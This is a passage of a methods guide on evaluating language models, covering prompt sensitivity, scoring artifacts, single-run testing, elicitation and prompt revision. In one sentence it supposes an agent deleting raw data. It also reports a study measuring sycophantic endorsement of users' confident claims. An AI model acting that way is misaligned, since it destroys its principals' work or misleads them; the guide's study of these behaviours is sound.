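In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a set of difficult science questions, with prompts that began either "Please answer" or "I order you to answer". They repeated every question 100 times per condition. For GPT-4o, the choice of wording changed accuracy on single questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the changes balanced out over the whole set.

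The 60-point shifts are the most extreme, and Meincke and colleagues did not correct for the number of questions they compared. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, because with 100 runs per condition the standard error of a difference is at most 7 points. However, they used temperature zero, which may have exaggerated the shifts. At that setting, a small effect of wording can flip a near-tied answer in almost every run. For a screening team, the shifts mean that two wordings with equal accuracy may still select different studies.

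Newer models have replaced Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so these figures show that the effect can occur but are a poor guide to its size today.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Suppose the gold label is "exclude" and the model writes "This study should not be included". A program that looks for the exact word "exclude" marks the answer wrong. If one wording of the prompt tends to produce the bare label and another a full sentence, accuracy will seem to depend on the wording even though the decisions are the same.

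Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25 to 90 percent when the scoring compared the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When an LLM judge read the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

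The objection probably applies to part of Mizrahi and colleagues' results. They required an exact match when scoring 29 of the 39 tasks. For the other ten, they used the benchmark's own script, which seemed to contain an error for at least one task. It is unclear how much of the variation would remain with better scoring.

Some variation remained even when people did the scoring. Hua and colleagues had annotators check answers to 50 questions per benchmark. All 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on 73 percent of the questions overall and on 52 percent of those in GPQA Diamond, the science set from the Wharton report. The researchers conclude that templates have minimal impact. This is fair for average scores, but the choice of template matters more to a team that uses the individual answers as data, because over a quarter of the questions were answered correctly with some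 templates and incorrectly with others.

Agreement across 12 templates is a strict test. A model with a 97 percent chance of answering a question correctly under each template would be right under all 12 only 69 percent of the time. Each template was also run only once, so some of the mixed verdicts may be due to run-to-run variation.

Scoring errors and luck can both look like effects of prompt wording. *A hierarchical memory architecture overcomes context limits in long-horizon multi-agent computational modeling* (2026) describes AI agents that had to choose a statistical model of how a drug's concentration and effect change over time. The eight prompts ranged from a 1,383-character expert brief to a 134-character instruction. A vague prompt and the shortest one initially counted as failures, but rescoring showed that both had led to the correct model. The expert brief led to the wrong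 model on its first run and the right one when the researchers ran it again unchanged. Rerunning a prompt only after it fails gives it an extra chance, so a fair comparison would rerun all eight.

### Choosing between the average, the worst and the best wording

A team that will use one tested wording to screen 5,000 abstracts only needs to know the accuracy of that wording. A claim that "this model can screen abstracts" covers prompts written by many people, so it needs to be based on the average or median accuracy across wordings. If a tool's users write their own instructions, its evaluation also needs to include accuracy at the low end of the range.

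Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using a model's score with its best wording for a single application, and its average score across wordings to judge robustness. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74 percent with its best wording but averaged 17 percent. For platforms with many uses, they also propose a combined score, which multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best and average scores. Falcon-7B's combined score on this task is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32.

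The highest and lowest scores become more extreme as a researcher tries more wordings. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, use percentiles instead. They treat the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as the experience of a user who knows little about prompting.

Luck also inflates the best wording's score. If 20 wordings were equally good and the team ran each once on its 200 development abstracts, the run-to-run noise estimated earlier would make the winner look about 2.7 points better than it is. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise confirming the winner on new items.

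The choice of summary affects the error as well. Let V be the number of wordings, drawn at random from all the reasonable ones. With N items and K runs of each wording per item, a simplified version of Messing's formula gives the variance of the average accuracy as

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{BP}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{NVK}$$

The earlier formula for a single wording had only the first and last terms. Here σ_B² is the variance between items after averaging over wordings, σ_P² is the variance between the wordings' average accuracies, and σ_BP² is the variance due to accuracy on some items being unusually high or low with particular wordings. Labelling more abstracts does not reduce σ_P²/V.

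Suppose the wordings' accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the other variances are 0.065 between items, 0.02 for particular combinations of wording and item, and 0.0425 between repeated runs of the same wording on the same item. Running one wording five times on each of the 400 test abstracts then estimates the average accuracy over wordings with a standard error of 2.5 points. Running five wordings once each on the same abstracts also takes 2,000 runs but reduces the standard error to 1.7 points.

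Ignoring variation between wordings can make a large study's confidence intervals too narrow. Messing used LLM judges to compare pairs of chatbot answers, and calculated ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals from a single judge and a single wording. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78 percent of the intervals contained the average over all his judges and wordings, because the additional comparisons had narrowed the intervals around the result for one judge and one wording.

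### Estimating a distribution with few runs

Testing 100 wordings on 400 abstracts would take 40,000 runs. PromptEval, the method of Polo and colleagues, fills in most of that grid statistically. With a budget of 800 runs, it would work like this:

1. Spread the runs evenly, so that each wording gets eight abstracts and each abstract gets two wordings.
2. Give each wording v a quality θ_v and each abstract i a difficulty β_i, and fit them to the observed results with

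$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_v - \beta_i)}}$$

3. Estimate each wording's accuracy from its eight actual results and the formula's predictions for the other 392 abstracts.
4. Sort the 100 estimates and read off the median and the other percentiles.

Results on eight abstracts alone provide very little information about a wording. But if those eight happened to be hard, results from other wordings can show this, and the estimate adjusts for it. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. Better versions of PromptEval also use a numerical summary of each wording's text, so that results for one wording help estimate the performance of similar ones. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the percentiles of performance across 100 wordings using only as many runs as two ordinary evaluations. The extremes generally needed more runs than the median.

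The formula assumes that a better wording is better on every item. The Wharton result contradicts this, since politeness helped on some questions and hurt on others. Such differences partly cancel in an average, so PromptEval can still work well for its main purpose, but it can't be relied on to predict which abstracts will change. Averages also hide differences between topics. For 15 open models, Polo and colleagues found fairly small spreads between wordings on MMLU overall, but spreads of around 10 points within individual subjects.

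*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) addresses how many wordings of a task a researcher needs to test. It defines an evaluation as reliable if the mean and variance of its scores each have less than a 10 percent chance of differing by more than 0.01 from their values over all meaning-preserving variations. For accuracy, a difference of 0.01 in the mean is one percentage point.

To find how many variations to use, a researcher runs a cheap reference model on about 100 of them and treats the results as the truth. She then draws many random subsets of each size, starting from one variation, and records how far each subset's results differ from the full set's. The number to use is the smallest subset size at which 95 percent of the subsets give results close enough to the full set's. The other models then need only that many variations.

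For the mean alone, a rough formula is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_P}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

where ε is the acceptable error. With ε at one point, a standard deviation of 1 point between wordings calls for about 4 wordings, 2 points for about 16 and 3 points for about 35. The procedure itself will give somewhat lower numbers, because a subset of the 100 variations gets closer to the full set simply by including more of it. Lior and colleagues found that the required number differed between models and between benchmarks. A small Llama model gave a safe upper bound for a larger one, but this doesn't guarantee that it would do so for a model from another company.

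### Whether one wording is reliably the best

In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (June 2026), Du, Liang and colleagues tested whether the prompt that ranks first on one sample of questions also ranks first on another. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, MMLU and the school mathematics set GSM8K, and ranked them on five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions. The random seeds changed only which questions were sampled.

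With 200 questions, the average correlation between rankings ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, depending on the model and benchmark. Yet two samples gave the same best prompt at most 30 percent of the time, and for one model on MMLU they never did. GSM8K had the higher rank correlations for two of the three models, although Du and colleagues describe MMLU as the more stable benchmark.

The three models were small and fairly old, and even with the selected prompts they answered only 23 to 37 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly. That is low for school mathematics, so the scoring may have missed some correct answers. It is still plausible that, in general, bad prompts are easy to spot and good ones score so similarly that a different sample changes their order. Choosing a slightly worse prompt from several near-equal ones loses little accuracy, but the data don't justify calling the chosen prompt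 the best.

Du and colleagues suggest penalising prompts with variable scores. Their rule subtracts the standard error across samples from each prompt's mean score and picks the prompt with the highest result. It did better than picking the highest mean in six of 18 settings, worse in four and the same in eight, which is weak evidence that it helps.

### How large the effect is in newer models

Romanou and colleagues measured several kinds of change on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind:

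| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra symbols or spaces around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing barely affected Claude's performance, but typos still lowered it. Each figure is for the worst change in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. A team can correct the typos in its own instructions but may have to accept them in the abstracts, especially if these come from scanned pages.

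Romanou and colleagues attribute more than 25 percent of the variance in the commercial models' results to these changes, and about half for most of the open models. They ran each version of a question only once, so these shares may include run-to-run variation, and they treat them as upper limits. Letting Claude reason before answering raised its accuracy, but the average loss from word-level changes fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

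Other results for recent models are more reassuring. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test with either no special prompt, an expert persona or a fixed answer format. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points for either model, but both scored about 98 percent, which left little room for it to vary. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* found no statistically reliable change in four models on 262 vetted paraphrases. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on recognising robot collisions, where the best accuracy was below 60 percent. Rewording the prompt didn't change the conclusions about which camera views helped.

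*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 11 variants of each of 12,000 instructions. Instructions with higher average scores had a smaller spread between variants, and a linear fit explained 70 percent of the differences in spread. This is partly because scores near the maximum can't vary much. The result still suggests that stable scores on an easy task don't guarantee stable scores on a hard one.

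Rewording a prompt can still completely change how a very small model behaves. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), the smallest Qwen3 model could either approve a case or pass it on for further review. With the original prompt, it passed on nearly every case and wrongly approved about 1 percent of the relevant ones. With two of three neutral paraphrases, it approved every case, including 100 percent of those it should have passed on. Its ability to tell good cases from bad was close to chance with every prompt. Similarly, if a screening model excluded every abstract with one wording and included every abstract with another, its recall would go from 0 to 100 percent, but no wording would make it useful.

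Wording can also change the size of an effect. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much more often models endorse a claim when the user asserts it confidently. The effect was positive with all three families of prompts, but it ranged from 20.1 to 42.5 points. In a separate test of 48 cases in Twi, a language of Ghana, Qwen3-8B chose the target answer 70.8 percent of the time with the original wording and 4.2 percent with a paraphrase. *AfriSyCo* concludes that the wording is part of what such a test measures. Averaging over more wordings would give a more precise number but hide that the effect nearly disappears with some of them. Researchers who find differences this large should report the result for each wording, because picking one afterwards would let them choose the size of the effect they report.

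## What one output can and cannot show

Results vary between runs and between wordings, and the case against single-shot evaluation follows from that. It has three premises:

1. A model's output depends on the run and on the configuration.
2. One output is a single draw from the distribution of one configuration.
3. A claim that a model is good at a task concerns the whole distribution: how often the model gets the task right across the items, runs and reasonable configurations that the claim covers.

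If all three hold, one output can't support the claim. They hold for most of what researchers want to know about a model, but each has exceptions, and in some of those cases one output is enough.

### Testing the premises

Luebbert, who builds tools for tracking viral outbreaks, gives an example of how much results can vary between runs. She and her colleagues asked AI agents to retrieve sets of virus sequences from a public database. For one Ebola query, the correct set had 266 sequences, but Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, returned 106 in one run, 15 in another and 5 in a third, all from the same prompt. The team then used each set to estimate when the viruses in the 2014 outbreak last had a common ancestor. The correct set gave January 2014, the set of 106 gave April 2014, and one of the smaller sets gave 1922. Anyone would be suspicious of 1922, but a researcher who had seen only the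 run with 106 sequences might well have published April 2014.

Some configurations, such as GPT-6.2 Astra on *Humanity's First Exam*, hardly vary from run to run. But a researcher can't tell from one run whether hers is one of them.

How much does a single draw reveal? Suppose the screening team knows nothing about q, the chance that the model gets a certain abstract right, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After one correct output, Bayes' rule gives q the probability density

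$$p(q \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{q}{\int_0^1 q\,dq} = 2q$$

The chance that q lies below x is then x², so the middle 95 percent of the distribution runs from 16 to 99 percent. The team has learned little more than that the model is probably not hopeless on this abstract.

A long output can contain more information than a short one. If an agent works for two days and makes a hundred decisions, an expert who reads the whole record learns a lot about how the agent works. But the decisions share a context, and an early mistake can spoil many later ones, so they provide far less evidence than a hundred independent samples would.

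Claims about a model usually concern the whole distribution of its outputs, but there are important exceptions. A researcher who wants a script and can check it thoroughly doesn't need to know what the model would have written on another run. One output is also enough to show that something can happen, or to refute a claim that it never does. For example, a single run in which an agent deletes the raw data shows that the agent can do this.

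Whether a success or a failure is more informative depends on the claim. One verified success is enough to show that a model *can* do a task, while one failure shows little about whether it can. A failure is more informative when the claim is that a model is *reliable*. Suppose a configuration is either excellent, with 95 percent of its answers right, or mediocre, with 60 percent right, and the team considers the two equally likely. One correct answer raises the probability that it is excellent only from 50 to 61 percent, because a mediocre configuration would often have been right too. One wrong answer lowers that probability from 50 to 11 percent.

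### What a success proves

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, there is a fixed δ greater than zero such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case. The refutation is an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, so the exponent eventually falls below δn for any δ. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a proof in Lean and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found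 the core algorithm with no human input.

The theorem stands whether the proof took one attempt or a million. What the proof can't supply is a success rate. With k independent attempts that each succeed with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 63 percent chance of at least one success if it gets a thousand attempts, which is the same chance that a model with a 63 percent success rate has in a single attempt. Both would produce the same Lean file, but a mathematician who wants help with her own problem would have very different prospects with each. She would need to know how many attempts the model made, and how many other open problems it had tried without success.

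A success proves ability only if it would be unlikely without the ability. That rules out lucky guesses, such as a single correct "include", and remembered answers, which are harder to spot. In a talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed to a coding benchmark with perfect results on problems from before 5 September 2021 and no correct results on later ones. The obvious explanation is that the model had seen the older solutions in training. The correct programs worked, but they were poor evidence that the model could write new ones. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't have this problem, since there was no known refutation to remember.

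### What a failure leaves open

A model can get something wrong for reasons other than a lack of ability. The run may have been unlucky, or the prompt may have left out a criterion that the reviewers applied without writing it down. The model may have run out of tokens, lacked a tool or refused. The reading rule may have marked a correct answer wrong, or the gold label may be wrong.

Elicitation means removing these other reasons as far as is practical. It is cheapest to begin with the outputs themselves, because reading ten failures often shows that eight of them have the same cause. After that, a reasonable effort includes:

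- several runs of the same prompt, and several wordings that state the task completely
- versions with and without worked examples, since GPT-5.4 did far better without them on the contract clauses described earlier
- a high reasoning effort and enough tokens to finish
- the settings that the provider recommends for long tasks
- the tools that a competent person would use for the job

Luebbert's team tested agents on 120 queries about 40 pathogens. Without special tools, the agents' average accuracy ranged from 16.9 to 91.3 percent. Many errors arose because the database's website applies filters that programs can't request directly. The team wrote a retrieval program that reproduces those filters, and with it every agent scored above 90 percent and the best reached 99.7. The earlier scores accurately measured how well the agents retrieved sequences without help, but they didn't show that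 the weaker models couldn't understand the queries.

Elicitation must not supply the answer. A researcher who tells the model which step of a proof is wrong has contributed to the proof, and one who supplies a key lemma has contributed more. Help is legitimate in a test if the researcher could give the same help on problems whose answers they don't know.

Elicitation cannot prove that a model is unable to do something, because an untried prompt might work. It therefore makes sense for the team to choose a stopping point before starting. One rule is to stop when several changes in a row have not improved results on the development set by more than run-to-run noise. Another is to stop when elicitation has taken more time than the model would save. Screening 5,000 abstracts by hand takes weeks, so elicitation is worth a few days but not a few months. A mathematician with a proof checker can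 reasonably continue longer, because she would be happy with a success rate of one percent.

The conclusion should be no broader than what was tested. If a configuration fails an item in 30 independent runs, a success rate above 10 percent is implausible for that configuration and item. Readers can assess and improve on a claim such as "It failed in 30 runs of each of four prompts, with code execution and web search," but not on "The model can't do it."

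### ChatGPT's supposed decline in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on fixed prompts. The March version correctly answered whether a number was prime 97.6 percent of the time, and the June version 2.4 percent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent. Many people took these results as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

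Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence that the model had lost any capability. Every number in the prime test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so neither was really testing the numbers. Both versions would have scored near 50 percent on a set with equal shares of primes and non-primes. The June version had also begun to wrap its programs in formatting marks, which could make even correct code fail when software ran the raw output.

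The mistake was to infer from one prompt's failure that the model could no longer do the task, without trying to get the right output another way. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that slightly different prompts were now needed to elicit the same capability. The published results therefore couldn't show a decline in GPT-4's capability between March and June, but this doesn't prove that it was just as capable in June.

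The original finding was still useful to anyone with a fixed pipeline, because software that extracts programs from raw output will break on new formatting marks whether or not the model's ability has changed. The study also shows that a large number of items doesn't make a test sound if they all have the same correct answer. Its 500 primes gave a precise measure of how often the model said "prime", but they couldn't show whether it could tell primes from composite numbers.

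### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 percent on it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, as reporting that the same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup.

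The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The adapted one, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a full set of scores for the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra:

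| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort appears to make a difference of up to 45 points in the standard setup but only about 3 points with the adapter. A conclusion about one part of the configuration can therefore depend on another part, and a researcher who tested only one setup would not have seen this.

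OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9 percent score. That was the highest of six similar scores and came from the third-highest level of effort, so a repeat would probably score slightly lower. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the result to the harness, the software around the model. The harness does explain the gap, since the model was the same, but it doesn't contain solutions to the games. It lets the model keep its own earlier thoughts, which isn't considered an aid when human players do it.

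An earlier case shows how easily a poor setup can make a model look less able than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3 percent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read the game records and found that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model repeatedly had to work out the game again. When the setup kept the reasoning and condensed older material, the model scored 38.3 percent and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra later showed the same kind of gain.

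ARC Prize defends the standard setup as a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, and now reports both scores because they serve different purposes. This seems the right policy. The adapted score is relevant to a researcher who will use the model through OpenAI's own software, and the standard score to one who wants to compare models under equal conditions. The mistake is to compare one model's standard score with another's adapted score. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79 percent on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). That was almost nine points ahead of Astra under the same conditions, but it would look like a clear defeat next to Astra's adapted score of 100 percent.

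The percentages measure how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so a score of 70.3 percent doesn't mean that it failed to solve 30 percent of the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public set, even though people can solve every game.

### Hidden attempts and human guidance

Anyone can look up what differed between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores, but a reported discovery often comes without that information. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents had noticed an array of repeated DNA next to the gene for a known type of enzyme. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, now the basis of gene editing, as an unusual pattern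 of repeats.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares the announcement with Anthropic's technical report. The search used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens over 21.5 hours. In the first phase, the agents worked without human intervention and wrote reports for human reviewers. In the second, the scientists directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code, although the announcement had limited the scientists' involvement to the initial prompt and the lab work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

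Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that the finding was new. His team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing. The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worried that this material had been used in training. In a later CNN story, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), he called the result "essentially the same finding" but did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Other biologists object to the word "discovery". *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post arguing that spotting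 an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what it does.

Anthropic replies that it knows of no earlier publication on the system, that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team has no access to them. It acknowledges that the system's function is still unknown and that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at MIT and the Broad Institute who reviewed the paper, called the finding "genuinely intriguing".

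Both sides could be largely right. The repeats are in the DNA regardless of how many agents looked for them, and two groups that search the same databases can find the same pattern independently. Mestre's four years of work are evidence that his team was first, but they don't show that its data leaked, and nobody has produced evidence against Anthropic's denial. The critics have a stronger case on human guidance, because Anthropic's own technical report describes a phase that its scientists directed.

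None of this gives a success rate. The 949 sessions were parts of one search, so "one discovery in 949 attempts" would be as misleading as "one discovery in one attempt". To judge how good Claude is at this kind of work, a reader would need to know how many searches Anthropic ran and how many of the reported patterns were already known or meaningless. Anthropic could also run the same prompt ten more times from the start, with no further direction, and count how many of those runs find the repeats. This is quite feasible, since each search takes 21 hours.

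Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* comes closer to this because it shows the failures as well as the hits. It reports the share of all tested designs that bound to their target, which ranged from 0 to 90 percent depending on the target. But a prompt can also contain human guidance. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Claude received a protocol of roughly 16,000 words. An agent can follow such a document without further human help, though its results then reflect the protocol writer's expertise as well as Claude's ability.

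### Isolating one skill with TasteVal

One way to find out what a model contributes is to hold everything else constant. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) does this for one part of research skill, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. An ordinary test of an AI researcher mixes this skill with programming, since a good idea fails if the code is bad. In *TasteVal*, the model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and never writes experimental code. Claude Opus 4.8 always acts as the Coder, which implements each experiment and reports the results.

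The benchmark has eight machine-learning tasks, such as selecting training data, and each run gets up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models with six runs per task. They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same Coder, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. A model's score is its *compute multiplier*. For two runs that end at different scores, let s be the lower one. Then

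$$M = \frac{\text{chip hours the expert needed to reach } s}{\text{chip hours the model needed to reach } s}$$

If the expert took 40 hours to reach s and the model took 20, M is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs with a geometric mean, so a run in which the model was four times as fast as the expert (M = 4) and one in which it was four times as slow (M = 1/4) balance out to an average of 1.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide even after 42 runs (the model refused one of the eight tasks), mainly because the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. The result of a single run on a single task could have been far above or below 2.30. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the model, because its score averages all its runs while the human baseline takes the best of at least two people. The refusals count as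 missing data, which is sensible for a measure of skill, but a laboratory that needed the eighth task done would count them as failures.

Isolating a skill can also suppress it. A Researcher that never sees the code might miss a bug it would otherwise have caught. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, and it scored 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the split. The interval for the ratio between the two scores runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so the split is unlikely to reduce this model's performance by more than about a third, but a smaller loss is still possible. They also acknowledge that their elicitation was limited. When they made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53 percent higher cost, though the interval for the improvement includes no gain.

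In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 tended to rely on single runs and rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The strongest human experts measured run-to-run variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation.

### Where single-run tests are defensible

People who rely on single runs reasonably point out that users often ask once and take the answer they get. This is a good reason to report single-run accuracy rather than the best of ten attempts, but measuring that accuracy takes more than one run. If a model is right 83 percent of the time, a user who asks once has an 83 percent chance of a correct answer, but an evaluator who asks once sees only one right or wrong answer and can't work out the 83 percent from it.

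Cost is a more serious obstacle. The twelve scores in the table for GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000, and running everything five times would have cost $1.8 million. The variance formula for repeated runs implies that a limited budget is usually better spent on running more tasks once each than on repeating a few tasks many times. Repeating even a handful of tasks would still show roughly how large the noise is. In the table, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 percent on the standard setup with no reasoning and 17.5 percent with low reasoning. The difference may be real, or one of the scores may be a fluke, and repeating those two conditions would help to tell which.

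A laboratory that can afford to compare a model with one human expert can also afford to run the model more than once. Opus 5.5's runs on TasteVal cost an average of $282 each, or about $12,000 for all 42, while a single attempt by a human expert cost $9,123.

A large set of items averages out the noise in the overall score, as the 400 test abstracts showed, but it can't remove an influence that all the items share. Every game on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup was affected by the same loss of memory, so ten thousand games would have measured the same misleading number more precisely. The average also doesn't show which individual answers would change on a second run.

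Allowing unlimited retries can flatter a model if only the best run is reported. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 99.4 percent chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and a report that mentions only the success makes it look excellent. Reporting the average of all hundred runs, which would be about 5 percent, avoids this problem. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs, is a fair measure when the user can make k attempts and recognise a correct one. With a proof assistant, k can be in the thousands. If an expert needs an hour to check each proposed experiment and has one working day, k is about eight.

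## Revising a prompt as a controlled procedure

Suppose the screening team's first prompt misses too many relevant studies, so the team starts rewording it. Without a fixed procedure, the team can't tell an improvement from a lucky run, and after twenty edits nobody will remember which ones mattered.

### From first draft to frozen prompt

A controlled revision goes in this order:

1. Write down the task definition and the criterion for success.
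2. Split the labelled items into a development set and a test set, and put the test set away.
3. Run the first prompt several times on the development set.
4. Read the errors and sort them by cause.
5. Make one change and write down the reason for it.
6. Run the old and new prompts on the same development items, during the same few days.
7. Log the new version with its scores, even if the team rejects it.
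8. Stop by a rule fixed beforehand, such as ten revisions in total or three in a row without a clear gain.
9. Freeze the prompt and the rest of the configuration.
10. Run the frozen configuration on the test set once and report the result, whatever it is.

The success criterion needs more thought than it usually gets. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (Susnjak, 2026) scores a screening prompt by giving 1 point for a correct decision, 0.4 for including an irrelevant study and 0 for missing a relevant one. Missing a relevant study therefore loses more points than including an irrelevant one, but a prompt can still score well with no recall if few records are relevant. About 62 percent of the records in Susnjak's data were relevant, judging by the reported accuracy, precision and recall, compared with only 4 percent in the exercise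 review. A prompt that excluded every abstract in the exercise review would score 0.96, the same as its plain accuracy. Susnjak calls the 0.4 a policy choice rather than a recommended default. A safer criterion for the exercise team would be to require a recall of at least 95 percent and choose, among the prompts that reach it, the one with the fewest irrelevant inclusions.

That criterion is hard to apply to a random development set of 200 abstracts, which contains only about eight relevant ones, so each one missed lowers recall by about 12.5 percentage points. The team can add more relevant abstracts, for instance from earlier reviews on the same subject, because it uses the development set to find errors and compare prompts. The test set should stay random because the team uses it to estimate how the prompt will perform on the remaining abstracts.

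Suppose the first prompt gets 25 development abstracts wrong in at least four of five runs. Eleven describe trials with participants of mixed ages. The reviewers included such a trial if it gave separate results for older adults, but the prompt leaves out this rule. Six have gold labels that look doubtful, and the reviewers should settle those without considering which answer would raise the score. In three cases the model wrote "include, pending full text" and the reading rule counted that as wrong. The remaining five have nothing obvious in common.

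The eleven mixed-age trials are a reason to add the missing rule to the prompt. Because the rule comes from the reviewers' own criteria, the gold labels stay valid. Susnjak separates a fixed "task contract" (the criteria, the labels and the permitted outputs) from the surrounding instructions, which are the only part open to revision. Without this boundary, reviewers can easily drift into changing the inclusion criteria until they match what the model does.

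If a team adds an age rule, four worked examples and a higher reasoning effort together, accuracy may rise even though the examples hurt it. Making one change at a time helps separate these effects but is slow, so a team that only wants a good prompt could reasonably bundle several edits. Edits that make sense only together, such as a new "unclear" label and the instruction on when to use it, count as one change.

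Rerunning the old prompt is worthwhile even when its scores are already in the log, because the provider may have changed the model since those scores were recorded. Without the rerun, the team would attribute any resulting difference in scores to its edit.

Using the test set "once" means testing one frozen configuration, which may still involve several runs per abstract. If the result is disappointing, the team can go back to revising, but the old test abstracts then become development abstracts, and the team needs to label new ones for the next final test.

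### Comparing two prompts on the same items

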